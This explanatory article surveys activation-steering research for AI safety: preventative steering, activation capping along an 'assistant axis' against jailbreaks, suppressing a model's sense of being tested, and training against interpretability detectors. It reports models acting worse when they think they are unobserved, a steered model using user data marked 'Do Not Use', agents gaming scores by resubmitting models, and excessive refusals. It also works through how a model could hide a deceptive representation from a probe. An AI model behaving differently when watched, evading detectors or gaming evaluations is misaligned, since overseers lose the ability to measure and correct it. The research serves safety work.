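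Developers sometimes want to keep the training data but avoid the trait it produces. Preventative steering does this by adding the trait's vector during training and removing it afterwards. Suppose the strength of the trait in a model's answers is w + s, where w comes from the weights and s from steering, and the answers fit the training data when the strength is 1. Without steering, training raises w from 0 to 1. If researchers supply s = 1 throughout, the answers already fit the data, so training leaves w at 0 and the trait disappears when the steering stops. If they supply only s = 0.4, training raises w to 0.6, and that much of the trait remains after the steering stops.

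Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves scores on the MMLU tests of general ability. Tang and colleagues checked it on three open models and also measured safety. They fine-tuned the models on data full of either sycophancy or hallucination (made-up facts), which raised the trait's score from 4–34% to 89–100%. Changing the strength of the steering moved MMLU scores by at most 2.1 percentage points, but much of the trait usually remained, and the models' willingness to help with harmful requests also changed.

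| Trait in the data | Model | Trait score with strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
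| Hallucination | Qwen 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector did much more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. Training on made-up facts seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may mostly have prevented that damage. Nobody would have predicted this beneficial side effect from the vector's label. The sycophancy results are less reassuring. In the larger Qwen model, one other measure of harmful compliance fell from 67% to 61%, but another rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even so, a developer who had checked only MMLU and the trait itself would have missed all these side effects.

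### The assistant axis

Researchers make persona vectors one trait at a time. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked instead for a direction that separates a model's usual character from every other character it can play. They had three open models answer 240 questions as themselves and then under five different instructions for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate. Each model's axis is the average activation vector for its ordinary answers minus the average over the roles.

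Models stayed near the assistant end of this axis in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when the simulated user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Distance from the assistant end correlated only moderately, between 0.39 and 0.52, with the rate of harmful answers to the next question. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far along the axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

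To keep models in character, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which intervenes only when the score along the axis falls below a floor τ:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

With v = (0.6, 0.8) again and τ = 1, activations of (2, 1) score 2.0, so the minimum is zero and the formula leaves them unchanged. Activations of (−1, −2) score −2.2, which is 3.2 too low, so the formula adds 3.2 times v. The result is (0.92, 0.56), which scores exactly 1. Ordinary steering would have changed both sets of activations.

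Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% in two models, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. If a jailbreak had worked 65% of the time, a 60% reduction would leave it working 26% of the time. The researchers chose the layers and the floor from many settings they had tried on these same tests, so the result probably slightly overstates how well capping works. Both models were also much less capable than the leading ones.

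Capping guarantees that no input can push the score on the assistant axis below the floor at the capped layers. This floor does not keep the system safe, because a model can evidently score well on that axis and still help a criminal. Lu and colleagues think a single linear direction probably doesn't fully capture the assistant character.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active on scenarios that could induce it to commit blackmail. These findings were the background to the steering experiment that raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%.

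Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments in which researchers inhibited that feature. In one scenario, the model was under pressure to improve a program and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature inhibited it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. Across the experiments, settings in which the model mentioned testing less often tended to produce more bad behaviour, though the trend was noisy. The model did not behave worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of them.

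The features explained much less of the model's behaviour when nobody steered it. Across 1,000 answers that an earlier version of the model gave to 100 tempting prompts, the features only weakly predicted which answers would be bad. Anthropic also points out that the model need not be scheming to produce these results, since recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

The effects were smaller or less clear in later models. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the awareness led to "modest increases" in some bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions, and had little effect elsewhere. Recognising a set-up may also help the model detect misuse in real conversations. If so, steering removed a safeguard that would still work after release, and made the model look worse than it is. In June 2026, Anthropic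 reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than its predecessors, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

Outside Anthropic, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing two models' awareness of being tested did not increase self-preservation in either. The direction may also not match its label. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open OpenAI model with sycophancy features raised its test awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features did.

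These results still matter for anyone who can test a model only from outside. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the conversations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 70% of the test conversations and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.4%, while the rate in real conversations will be 7.6%. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 from outside, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested.

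Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough to correct for this. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5, compared an early version of that model with Sonnet 4.5. Without written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests 26.5% of the time and the early Opus 4.5 12.7%. Yet the early Opus 4.5 was two to three per cent more accurate when the institute asked both models to tell tests from real use.

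Outside testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. The institute built a tool that simulates coding sessions, and models struggled to tell these from real ones, at least when the tasks were harmless. Testers don't need access to the model's activations to do this, though steering can help show where tests need more realism. Steering can't show how often the model actually misbehaves after release, because a steered model differs from both the model being tested and the model in use.

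### Prompting and ordinary training

Developers have little reason to steer a model through its internals if prompting or fine-tuning can produce the same change. In early 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared these methods in AxBench, a benchmark built on two small Gemma models. The task was to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Simple directions of the persona-vector type were among the best methods for detecting a concept, but they were worse than prompting at producing one. AxBench did not test whether a user could argue a model out of its instructions, which may be a weakness of prompting.

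In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a much larger comparison. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, saw its scores and tried again. They could use any intervention, whether or not it acted on the model's internals, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

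For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults those researchers worked on, although each researcher had one attempt and the agents had about 150.

The agents were free to choose their methods, so the 1,601 they produced are a rough guide to how useful knowledge of a model's inside currently is for controlling it. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples was the main technique in 56% of them, and training on preferences between pairs of answers in 28%. Only 24% used steering, usually alongside another technique. The agents tended to use methods the literature favoured, so steering's share partly reflects what human researchers had published.

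Sycophancy was the exception, with steering in 74% of the methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated that search with some techniques forbidden, and measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the best method closed:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on existing public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any data they could construct | 4.5% |
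| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a model learns to match the word probabilities of another copy of itself. The winning method first steered that copy away from sycophancy to make it a better teacher, and the finished model needed no steering. Steering probably accounts for much of the final rise from 18.7% to 26.4%, but the last search also allowed other techniques, and each row comes from a single search. Knowledge of the model's inside seems to have improved a method that was mostly ordinary training. *VSPO* (2026) similarly uses steering vectors during reinforcement learning.

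Ordinary training also has side effects. When the agents worked on all ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, their highest-scoring version got 48 points, but the researchers had to reject it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version got only 22.

Claude Sonnet 5 improved the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 without using any knowledge of the network's inside. Opus 4.8 was the more capable model, but this version had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could supply only training data, and with about 2,400 examples it raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is strong evidence that developers can change a behaviour without understanding the mechanism that produces it, but it applies only to faults that somebody has identified and can measure.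 Chen, Wen and Kirchner concede that the agents would have no target to work towards if a fault were unknown or very rare.

The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most often, they resubmitted the same model so that random variation might give it a better score. A fixed measure of success encourages such cheating, which is also the main worry about training a model on signals from its own activations.

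### Training on what a detector reports

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers should use interpretability during training, which it calls intentional design. According to Goodfire, a model currently learns everything its data imply. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Researchers can break down each update to the weights into its effects on labelled features. Goodfire wants to let them keep the improvement in arithmetic and discard the slang, and eventually to discard the kind of unwanted lessons that cause emergent misalignment.

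Critics fear that a model trained against a detector will learn to evade it. Suppose a layer represents an intention to deceive as the activations (2, 0) in two units, and a later unit adds them to get 2. A probe reads only the first activation. If training penalises the probe's reading but still rewards the results of deception, it can move the representation to (0, 2). The probe then reads zero, but the later unit still gets 2. The network doesn't have to plan this, because the optimiser finds weights that lower the penalty. Astral Codex Ten adds that repeatedly penalising the concept wherever it moves damages the other concepts represented there, and may make the model useless long before the concept is fully removed.

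Goodfire accepts much of this. It admits in its essay that a model naively trained against a probe learns to fool it, and that deleting the pirate direction from each update fails because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. It proposes avoiding penalties that work against what the model learns from the data. Preventative steering, which it names as an inspiration, supplies the trait during training instead of penalising it.

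Its main evidence comes from reducing hallucinations. Goodfire scored the model's answers with a probe run on a frozen copy of the model. Training therefore couldn't raise the score by changing the model's activations, although it might still have favoured wording that produced misleading activations in the copy. The method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. Surprisingly, the probe also still worked on the trained model.

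This shows that training on such a signal doesn't always ruin it. But the company ran the experiments itself, and hallucination is an easier case than hidden deception. People can check a model's claims against the facts and notice if the probe has stopped working, whereas the probe might be the only evidence of a hidden tendency to deceive.

The risk also grows with repetition. Suppose each round of training has a 20% chance of removing a fault, a 10% chance of hiding it from the detector, and otherwise leaves it visible. A developer who keeps training until the detector finds nothing will end up with a faulty model one time in three. Amodei's advice to keep the scan as an independent check is meant to prevent this.

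Goodfire proposes to train with one set of methods and test with another, for example sparse autoencoders during training and slower tools such as activation oracles before release. In the example, a second detector that caught 80% of the hidden faults would cut the share of faulty models among those that passed from a third to about 9%. If it missed the same faults as the first, the share would stay at a third. Goodfire acknowledges this limit, since the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent things. It describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use on a leading model.
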